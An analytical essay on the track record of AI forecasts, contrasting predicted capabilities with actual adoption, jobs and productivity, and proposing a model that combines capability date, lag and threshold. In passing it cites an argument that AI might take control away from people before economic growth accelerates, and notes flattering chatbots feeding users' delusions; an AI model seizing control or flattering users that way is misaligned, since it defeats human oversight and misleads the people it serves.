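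Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's but still more than three years too late. The 2054 date comes from the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey. The problem that AI solved was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

The panel may nevertheless score that forecast as correct. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave AI only a 2 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. He knew that LEAP counts a problem as solved when the Clay institute says so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before late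 2028, so Mayland's 2 per cent will look almost perfect even though AI had the ability more than a year before the deadline.

He gave a 40 per cent chance for 2030, twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on him was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. OpenAI solved one about twenty months later.

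### Have forecasters become too slow?

AI forecasts have sometimes been accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts for that year basically right on two tests, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 underestimated progress in language and programming but overestimated it in game-playing and robotics.

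*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error could be due to chance.

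Some company leaders have made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its list can't show how often the people who make them are right. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

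Todd blames his errors partly on misjudging small gains in test scores. He now thinks a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Someone who expects a fixed number of extra points each year will treat the early doublings as trivial and then fail to anticipate the rapid gains that follow. The International Energy Agency's flat solar projections failed in much the same way. Todd also gave too little weight to a faster trend that began in 2024, because he couldn't yet tell whether it would last.

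For most of the history of AI, prominent forecasters predicted advances too early. Herbert Simon, for example, expected machines to be able to do all human work by 1985. Moving forecast dates later to correct for this pattern would have improved Simon's forecast but made those of experts in 2022 worse, and a rule based on the last four years could fail just as badly.

Test scores may also exaggerate how much people underestimated AI's ability to do real work, because developers can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can mark, and those tasks are also convenient tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that the time horizon at 50 per cent reliability was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks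 with checkable answers.

AI models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of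 AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Records of actual work suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizons expected from models' general test scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The expected horizons were estimates converted from a different index, so the exact multiples mean little, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss as a statistical error. A forecaster could underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and still overestimate how soon it can take over much of a programmer's week.

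### Trying, regular use and delegation

Adoption figures for AI differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things. The table shows how five of these figures changed. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed working-age American adults. The Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

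| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% (August 2024) | 54.6% (August 2025) |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% (August 2024) | 37.4% (August 2025) |
| Working hours spent using it | 4.1% (November 2024) | 5.7% (August 2025) |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | 9.7% (August 2025) |
| Claude conversations that hand over a complete task | 27% (around the start of 2025) | 39% (August 2025) |

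More than half of adults had used generative AI by August 2025, but they used it for only about one working hour in eighteen. In the 2024 survey, 23 per cent of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and 9 per cent used it every working day. The Census figure for firms is lower than the figures from workers because many employees use AI on their own initiative, in firms that don't regard themselves as users. The Census figure also depends on how the question is worded. When the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function in late 2025, the share of firms reporting use rose to about 17 per cent almost at once.

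Few people made numerical forecasts of any of this beforehand. Firms in the Census survey did, because the Bureau also asks whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Early in 2024, their answers implied that 6.6 per cent would be using it by early autumn, and the actual share was about 6 per cent. These firms had an advantage over outsiders because they were forecasting their own behaviour over a short period.

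Todd reports that most members of LEAP's panel expected AI to assist about 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. By Bick and colleagues' estimates, the share had already passed 4 per cent a year earlier. The panel may have started from an older, lower estimate, in which case part of its error came from the starting point and not from its forecast of growth.

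*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expects AI use to reach 18 per cent of hours in 2030, and 15 per cent of adults to use AI for companionship every day. To reach 18 per cent from 5.7, use would have to grow by about 24 per cent a year. It grew at an annual rate of 55 per cent between the two surveys in the table, but nine months is too short a period to extrapolate from with much confidence.

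Spending on AI has also grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for its very fast timeline, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. These totals depend somewhat on accounting. Axios reported in October that one widely quoted figure for OpenAI was $20 billion higher than under its usual method, because it counted sales through partners in full. Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people use AI, since a few companies running agents all day can spend more than millions of casual users.

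It is harder to observe how much people delegate to AI than how much they use it. Appel and colleagues distinguish conversations in which people hand over a task and take the result from those in which they learn, check or revise along the way. The share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose by 12 points in about eight months. Among businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude, 77 per cent of uses were automated, compared with about half in the chat product. These figures cover one company's customers, more than a third of whose chats concerned programming, and we can't tell from them how often people relied on the results without checking.

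According to the same report, one reason some firms delegate little is that a complicated job often needs information that is scattered across a company's files or known only to its staff, and organising it can be expensive. Price seemed to matter less, since the tasks businesses gave Claude most often tended to cost more than the rare ones.

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, tried to measure what AI can do and how much people use it on the same scale. They tested an AI agent on nearly 5,000 simulated office tasks from nine occupations and compared the results with the tasks in public ChatGPT logs. The agent could do a larger share of the tasks than people were asking AI to do. It usually followed the right sequence of steps but got only about 60 per cent of the detailed operations right, so an employer would still have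 needed someone to check its work. Many of the logs came from much older models, so they probably understate current use.

### Jobs and productivity

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he reports that there hasn't been one. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. On this evidence, forecasters have recently been wrong about AI's abilities and right about its impact, which is the reverse of the common reading.

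A correct forecast that a technology will have no visible effect within a year or two shows little skill, because such forecasts are nearly always right. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Bolder forecasts of impact cannot be settled yet. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

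The most careful early evidence on jobs comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as programming, accounting and customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Where employers encouraged use of the models, 83 per cent of workers used them, compared with 47 per cent where employers did not. But users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time on average. The researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent.

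Their data stop at the end of 2024, when few people could leave an AI agent to work alone for an hour. They also compared people who had jobs, so the results provide little evidence about people employers never hired. Daniel Bell's figures on federal agencies in the 1960s had the same gap.

Younger workers may be the ones affected. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022 employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. The comparison held within firms, so trouble at particular companies can't explain it. But the fall could also reflect the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology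 companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described by Axios, covers a wider group. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

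The report gives AI as a possible cause. AI could hardly have been the main cause at first, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and very few firms used it. That spring also followed a hiring boom, which makes any later decline look steeper. AI is a more plausible cause of the fall since 2025, but a single national trend can't show whether the causes differed between the two periods. A better test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

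Call centres are a clearer case, because chatbots do much the same work as the staff. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who changed jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But in the Philippines, call centres and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association. Firms in rich countries could be moving work abroad and automating it at the same time, in which case the global total would combine both effects.

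In 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that American customer service jobs would fall by 5 per cent between 2023 and 2033. Revelio found a similar fall in less than three years, though for a different group of workers. If American employment has followed the global pattern, the Bureau correctly predicted a decline but underestimated its speed.

National productivity figures are not yet strong evidence either way. Workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues in 2025 reported time savings from AI equal to 1.6 per cent of all working hours. If firms had turned all of that time into output within three years, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. But annual American productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.7, and a real effect of half a point would be hard to distinguish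 from normal variation. Three years without faster growth would also be consistent with the J-curve, a technology that isn't worth its cost, or one that few people yet use intensively.

A few years of data are enough to reject a forecast of immediate mass unemployment and to detect changes of several per cent in a single occupation, but not to show whether AI's eventual effect will be small.

### Radiologists

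Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. That verdict is fair for the five-year date, but it does not separate what AI could do, whether hospitals used it and how many radiologists they needed.

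AI quickly matched radiologists on some narrow tasks. In 2017 a Stanford system outperformed four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays. Such systems often did worse on scans from other hospitals, and each could look for only a few conditions. General-purpose models were still well behind in September 2025, when GPT-5 diagnosed 30 per cent of cases in a test of 50 difficult scans, compared with 83 per cent for specialists and 45 per cent for trainees. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51 per cent two months later. So Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong about what AI would be able to do, regardless of adoption. His ten-year limit has only just passed, and at this rate of improvement he may not have been far off.

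Adoption has been slow even where AI worked well. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with 80,000 women, AI selected the scans that needed only one reader. This cut the reading by 44 per cent and found at least as many cancers as the usual method. Hospitals elsewhere have had to ask who pays for the software and who is liable for its mistakes. In a 2020 survey only about 30 per cent of American radiologists said they used AI, although regulators had approved dozens of products by then.

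Employment rose, whereas Hinton's advice implied it would fall. American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record, and the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent since 2016. One reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. Suppose reading takes 36 per cent of their time, as one study of three hospitals found, and AI halves that time. Each radiologist can then do about 22 per cent more work. If demand for scans grows by 4 per cent a year, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before within about five years.

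Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he had been right about the timing, he would also have had to forecast how much scanning patients would want and how radiologists would spend the time they saved.

### Self-driving cars

Forecasts about self-driving cars in the mid-2010s were unusually specific. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. The same year John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most of its rides would be in self-driving cars within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

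If the optimists meant only that somebody would run a driverless taxi service somewhere by 2021, they were right. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened one to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Ford never built its car and closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Zimmer's forecasts of adoption and car ownership both failed completely. Self-driving cars provided a negligible share of rides in 2021.

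Up to about 2020, driverless taxis were delayed mostly because the technology was not good enough. Companies had prototypes that handled ordinary traffic, but a taxi without a driver also has to cope with rare and dangerous situations. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman who had been hit by another vehicle, and GM gave up on robot taxis the following year. Arizona and several other states welcomed the cars, so regulation was not the main obstacle at first. Lack of demand was not the main obstacle either. By one market estimate, Waymo had about a quarter of the ride-hailing trips in its San Francisco service area by spring 2025, less than a year after opening to everyone there.

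Since then the limit has increasingly been how fast companies can build cars and depots, prepare new cities and get permits. Mayland compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly when he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He assumed that the share, 0.27 per cent in late 2024, would double every year, reaching 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 7.3 per cent in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year.

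Growth in 2025 was closer to the experts' rate. Waymo's paid rides rose from 150,000 a week in the autumn of 2024 to about 450,000 by the end of 2025. If the whole market stayed about the same size, Waymo's share was then roughly 0.8 per cent. But a single year without growth, for example after a serious accident, would reduce the experts' forecast from 7.3 per cent to 2.4 per cent, almost exactly Mayland's figure.

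## What follows for forecasts of transformative AI defined by impact

Forecasters who use the date when AI will gain an ability to predict when it will transform the economy assume that the transformation is certain to follow and will follow soon. People who study AI disagree about both assumptions.

### Adding a lag to the capability date

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for a long gap between AI's capabilities and its impact. They separate AI methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them and from the gradual process by which people and organisations change their habits to use those products. They think each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect transformative effects to take decades even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.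 They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean minor.

Some of their evidence comes from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for caution about newer techniques is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly flagging infections that doctors had already spotted.

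Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, reached a similar view by looking at everyday life. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error" for most people and argued that it has so far given them few tangible new goods. He thought the revolution could take a century.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that they studied the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can use a sepsis detector, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from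 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also argues that general-purpose AI needs little adapting to a particular job, because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such surveys count routine uses together with serious ones. The American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but its figure included turning dictation into notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The 76 and 12 per cent come from different surveys with different questions, so both could be accurate. Forecasts of when doctors will rely on AI need to assume a much longer lag than forecasts of when they will have tried it.

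Narayanan and Kapoor also cite "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 forecast by an opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later an author of *AI 2027*. They judge his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. He conceded the latter in a discussion with one of them. This is only one forecaster, chosen by his critics, but the example fits the common reading of the historical record unusually well.

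The two sides disagree about how long the lag between capability and impact will be and whether past technologies help predict it, but neither has shown that forecasters can leave it out.

### Whether AI can shorten its own lag

People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but advanced AI might itself help companies adopt it. It might write the software that connects it to a company's records, interview staff about how they do their jobs, and teach them a new way of working. It also runs on phones and computers people already own. Sarma and colleagues give this as the main argument for rapid diffusion, and add that competition between companies and between countries would push them to adopt AI sooner.

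How much time this saves depends on what the lag consists of. Suppose a firm would need ten years to get the full benefit of AI, of which six are integration work and four are spent waiting for permits, construction and new laws. If AI does the integration ten times faster, those six years shrink to about seven months and the lag falls to 4.6 years. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the lag is still just over four years.

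One small example suggests that product design can remove some delays quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to a technology and not use it. But they report that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, so that users did not have to change their habits.

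Self-driving cars are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor say the cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a future AI that learns from fewer examples could learn as quickly.

That reply addresses learning but not proof of safety. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death, however quickly its system learned. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, though, and the standard of proof is partly a choice, since a teenager can get a licence after a short test.

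Drug trials raise the same problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with sceptics that years-long trials could delay cures that AI discovers. But they think most sceptics stop there instead of asking the useful question, which is whether trials could be faster, for example by doing more of the testing on computers. A forecaster who treats the current length of trials as fixed is assuming that nobody will reform them.

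The deeper disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin two to ten years after 2025 and to produce systems so capable that current estimates of AI's limits will be irrelevant. Such systems could help persuade governments to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them.

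They have since given the possibility more weight. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improvement. He still doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on such open-ended work and its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. The experiment shows a current weakness but gives little evidence of how long it will last.

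The historical lags are therefore most useful for forecasts about AI that is only a little better than today's, and progressively less useful for forecasts about more capable AI.

### Effects that output would miss

Many forecasts of transformative AI use economic growth as the test. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that this is a mistake because AI might take control away from people before growth accelerates at all. He cares about the last date on which people could still prevent that, which would pass before the danger showed up in economic statistics. He called this view a strong opinion, lightly held.

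Kokotajlo criticised Cotra's definition of transformative AI, a roughly tenfold increase in the growth rate. He also criticised AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything on record. Kokotajlo also warned against using David Roodman's model of long-run growth to date transformative AI. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, which Kokotajlo calculated would put transformative AI in 2037.

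A technology can have decisive effects even if it makes up a small share of economic output. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of American output from 1942 to 1945. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that the most important adopters of AI will be AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. It adds that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since an official could decide a country's tariffs in a single session with a chatbot.

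Laboratories are the extreme case. Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026 was equal to about 0.2 per cent of American GDP. If a company of that size used its best model only for its own research instead of selling it, measured output would be slightly lower, but the effect on the future could be far larger.

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, that attackers, too, can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They judge such risks by whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and apply their argument about slow diffusion only to jobs and growth.

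Output can also be a poor guide to ordinary economic effects. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models what might happen if AI replaced workers very quickly, as a stress test, not a forecast. Chen calls output growth minus total wage growth "ghost GDP". If output grows by 5 per cent and total wages by 1 per cent, ghost GDP is four percentage points, and the headline figure looks excellent while most workers notice little improvement. Chen also expects employers to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which is hard to see in the statistics at the time because the missing jobs were never created.

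A commenter replied to Kokotajlo that figures for individual countries are more reliable than those for the whole world. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, since growth should accelerate there first, but thought most of his points still applied.

Christiano's view of AI progress supplies a stronger reply. He expects each improvement to reach the market and have visible effects before the next big one, so weaker AI would change the economy before the decisive kind arrived. Laboratories have good reason to sell their models, since they need money for computers, and so far they have done so. Their revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, while national economic growth has not been unusual. On this evidence, AI companies' sales would give an earlier warning than GDP, though neither would help if a laboratory stopped selling its models.

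GDP does have advantages. Statisticians with no stake in AI publish it every quarter, and no single company can distort it much. People have not agreed on what would mark a point of no return, and they might recognise one only years later. Kokotajlo argues convincingly against using GDP as an alarm, but that is no reason to stop using it to measure economic change.

### Thresholds that AI may never reach

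Supersonic airliners worked but never became common. AI could likewise pass any reasonable test of ability and still not change the economy enough to count as transformative under an impact-based definition.

Governments might prevent powerful AI from speeding up growth enough to count as transformative. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a forum post, describes a future in which governments keep very powerful AI tools out of fields such as housing and medicine, so the tools don't make everybody rich. Suppose such fields make up two fifths of the economy and grow by 2 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 30 per cent. The whole economy would then grow by about 19 per cent, which would be the greatest boom in history but just below Cotra's range of 20 to 30 per cent.

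A limit on adoption can have a similar effect. For his stress test, Chen assumes that AI will eventually be able to do 60 per cent of tasks and that firms will use it for 80 per cent of those, or 48 per cent of all tasks. Under these assumptions, AI that passed a test of being able to do most tasks would still fail a test of actually doing most of them. Chen's ceiling rests partly on studies of early language models, so it is probably too low now. In his model, job losses can also limit AI's impact, because workers who lose their jobs spend less. If this happens fast enough, the economy can shrink even though AI could produce more than before.

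A definition that requires AI to do all "economically valuable" tasks keeps getting harder to meet because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a task becomes cheap when machines take it over, and people turn to work that machines can't yet do. Naming a base year solves this. Karnofsky's longer definition referred to the jobs of 2016, and Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, weights tasks by their economic value in 2022. Davidson measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" perform, whether or not it is used for them, so slow adoption can't keep AI below his threshold.

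The counterargument is that these obstacles are unlikely to last forever. Countries regulate differently, and a government that kept AI out of medicine would see people live longer in countries that allowed it. The more AI could do, the more a country would lose by banning it, and people tend to try to remove obstacles that cause large losses. Many past technologies that looked stuck only lacked something that came later, as the videophone lacked broadband.

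A forecast with a deadline before 2070 resolves the same way whether the impact comes in 2070 or never. The forecaster does need to avoid counting the same obstacle twice, once as a long lag and again as a chance of permanent failure.

### Combining the ability, the lag and the threshold

Let C be the year in which AI gains the ability, L the lag in years, and q the chance that the impact ever reaches the threshold. Then

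P(impact by year T) = q × P(C + L ≤ T)

The lag here is conditional on AI reaching the threshold. It can be negative, because AI that falls short of the stated ability may be enough to produce the impact, as many experts on the LEAP panel seemed to expect.

Suppose a forecaster gives the ability a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2028, 40 per cent in 2032 and 30 per cent in 2040. The lag has a 30 per cent chance of being 2 years, 40 per cent of being 8 years and 30 per cent of being 20 years. The numbers are invented. If the lag doesn't depend on when the ability arrives, there are nine possible outcomes:

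| Ability arrives | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 8 years | Lag of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 (9%) | 2036 (12%) | 2048 (9%) |
| 2032 | 2034 (12%) | 2040 (16%) | 2052 (12%) |
| 2040 | 2042 (9%) | 2048 (12%) | 2060 (9%) |

Four of these fall in 2040 or earlier, with probabilities of 9, 12, 12 and 16 per cent. If AI is certain to reach the threshold eventually, the chance of impact by 2040 is therefore 49 per cent.

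But the lag probably does depend on the arrival date. If AI arrives early, firms, regulators and electricity grids will have less time to prepare. In the extreme case, arrival in 2028 always brings a lag of 20 years, arrival in 2032 a lag of 8, and arrival in 2040 a lag of 2. Impact then comes in 2048, 2040 or 2042, and the chance of impact by 2040 falls to 40 per cent.

Early arrival could plausibly shorten the lag instead. If AI arrives early because progress is very fast, much better systems will follow within a year or two, and they may do most of the integration. Suppose arrival in 2028 always brings a lag of 2 years and arrival in 2040 a lag of 20. The impact then comes in 2030, 2040 or 2060, and the chance of impact by 2040 rises to 70 per cent.

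The average impact date is 2043 in all three cases. Two people could agree on every probability for when AI gains the ability and for the lag before impact, and still differ by 30 percentage points on the probability of impact by 2040. Few published forecasts specify how the ability date and the lag are related, although much of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor is about this.

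The chance of ever reaching the threshold lowers all of these figures:

| How the lag relates to arrival | q = 1 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, long lag | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| No relation | 49% | 39% | 25% |
| Early arrival, short lag | 70% | 56% | 35% |

It also moves the median date. If lag and arrival are unrelated, impact becomes more likely than not in 2042 if q is 1, and in 2048 if q is 0.8. If q is below 0.5, it never does. Asking a sceptic for the median date of transformative AI may therefore produce a number that doesn't represent the sceptic's view.

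The same arithmetic shows how much news about AI's abilities should change a forecast of impact. With no relation and q equal to 1, the chance of impact by 2040 rises from 49 to 70 per cent if the ability arrives in 2028, and falls to 40 per cent if that year passes without it. Someone who is sure that the lag is 20 years would put the chance at zero in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent in saying that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They also accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so at least one kind of news about ability would matter to them.

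### Questions with observable answers

A narrow test can make an impact forecast easier to check, but the forecast may no longer be about impact. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95 per cent chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think passing such exams would not even show whether AI could replace professional workers.

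A better approach is to ask a separate question about each step between ability and impact. "AI will transform the American economy by 2040" might become:

| Step | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | By 2030, will an AI agent complete 80% of a secret set of software projects that take skilled people two weeks? | An independent testing group |
| Usefulness | By 2031, will staff with AI finish their normal work in half the time at the same quality? | A randomised trial in ordinary firms |
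| Use | By 2035, will AI assist 40% of working hours? | A repeated national survey |
| Delegation | By 2035, will large insurers settle half of their claims with nobody checking the decision? | Regulators' audits |
| Effect | Will TFP grow by more than 3% a year over any five years up to 2040? | Official statistics |

The question about usefulness needs a trial because people misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. A survey that asked these programmers how much time they had saved would have reported a speedup instead of a slowdown. Tools have improved enormously since early 2025, so the slowdown itself is out of date.

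None of these questions measures the lag directly. To do that, a forecaster has to ask conditional questions, such as how likely the TFP result is if an AI agent passes the software test by 2030, and how likely it is if no agent passes until 2036. Comparing the answers also shows whether the respondent expects the lag to be longer or shorter if the capability arrives early. Karger and colleagues' survey of economists came close to this, though only for abilities up to 2030. Sarma and colleagues would add conditions about policy, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance can't tell what would change that chance.

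The list should also cover effects that don't pass through the whole economy. One question might be whether AI does more than half of the research at any leading laboratory, but only the laboratories have the records needed to answer it, and they may not want to share them.

Any list of AI's possible impacts will leave some out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers did not expect AI companions to become popular, or some users to develop delusions while talking with flattering chatbots. The large-scale election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen.

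### Choosing a definition for a decision

People who need to prevent harm should usually act on what a model can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous when one malicious person can use it, even if it has few customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted policies that require stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should also agree in advance which AI abilities would make them reconsider their plans. One example is completing software projects of several weeks unaided. If the latest trend in METR's time horizons continued, in less than six months the best public models could do tasks that take people 80 hours, or two working weeks. They would succeed only half the time, and on tasks with checkable answers, so they would still fall short of Sarma and colleagues' example.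 Even so, a government that reviews its AI plans once a year could easily respond too late.

Other decisions depend on how much AI is used and for what. An electricity company needs to know how much computing its customers will buy, and the ability of the best model is a poor guide to that. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s for demand that never came. A medical regulator needs to know what doctors are using AI for, since checking a diagnosis and transcribing a note carry different risks.

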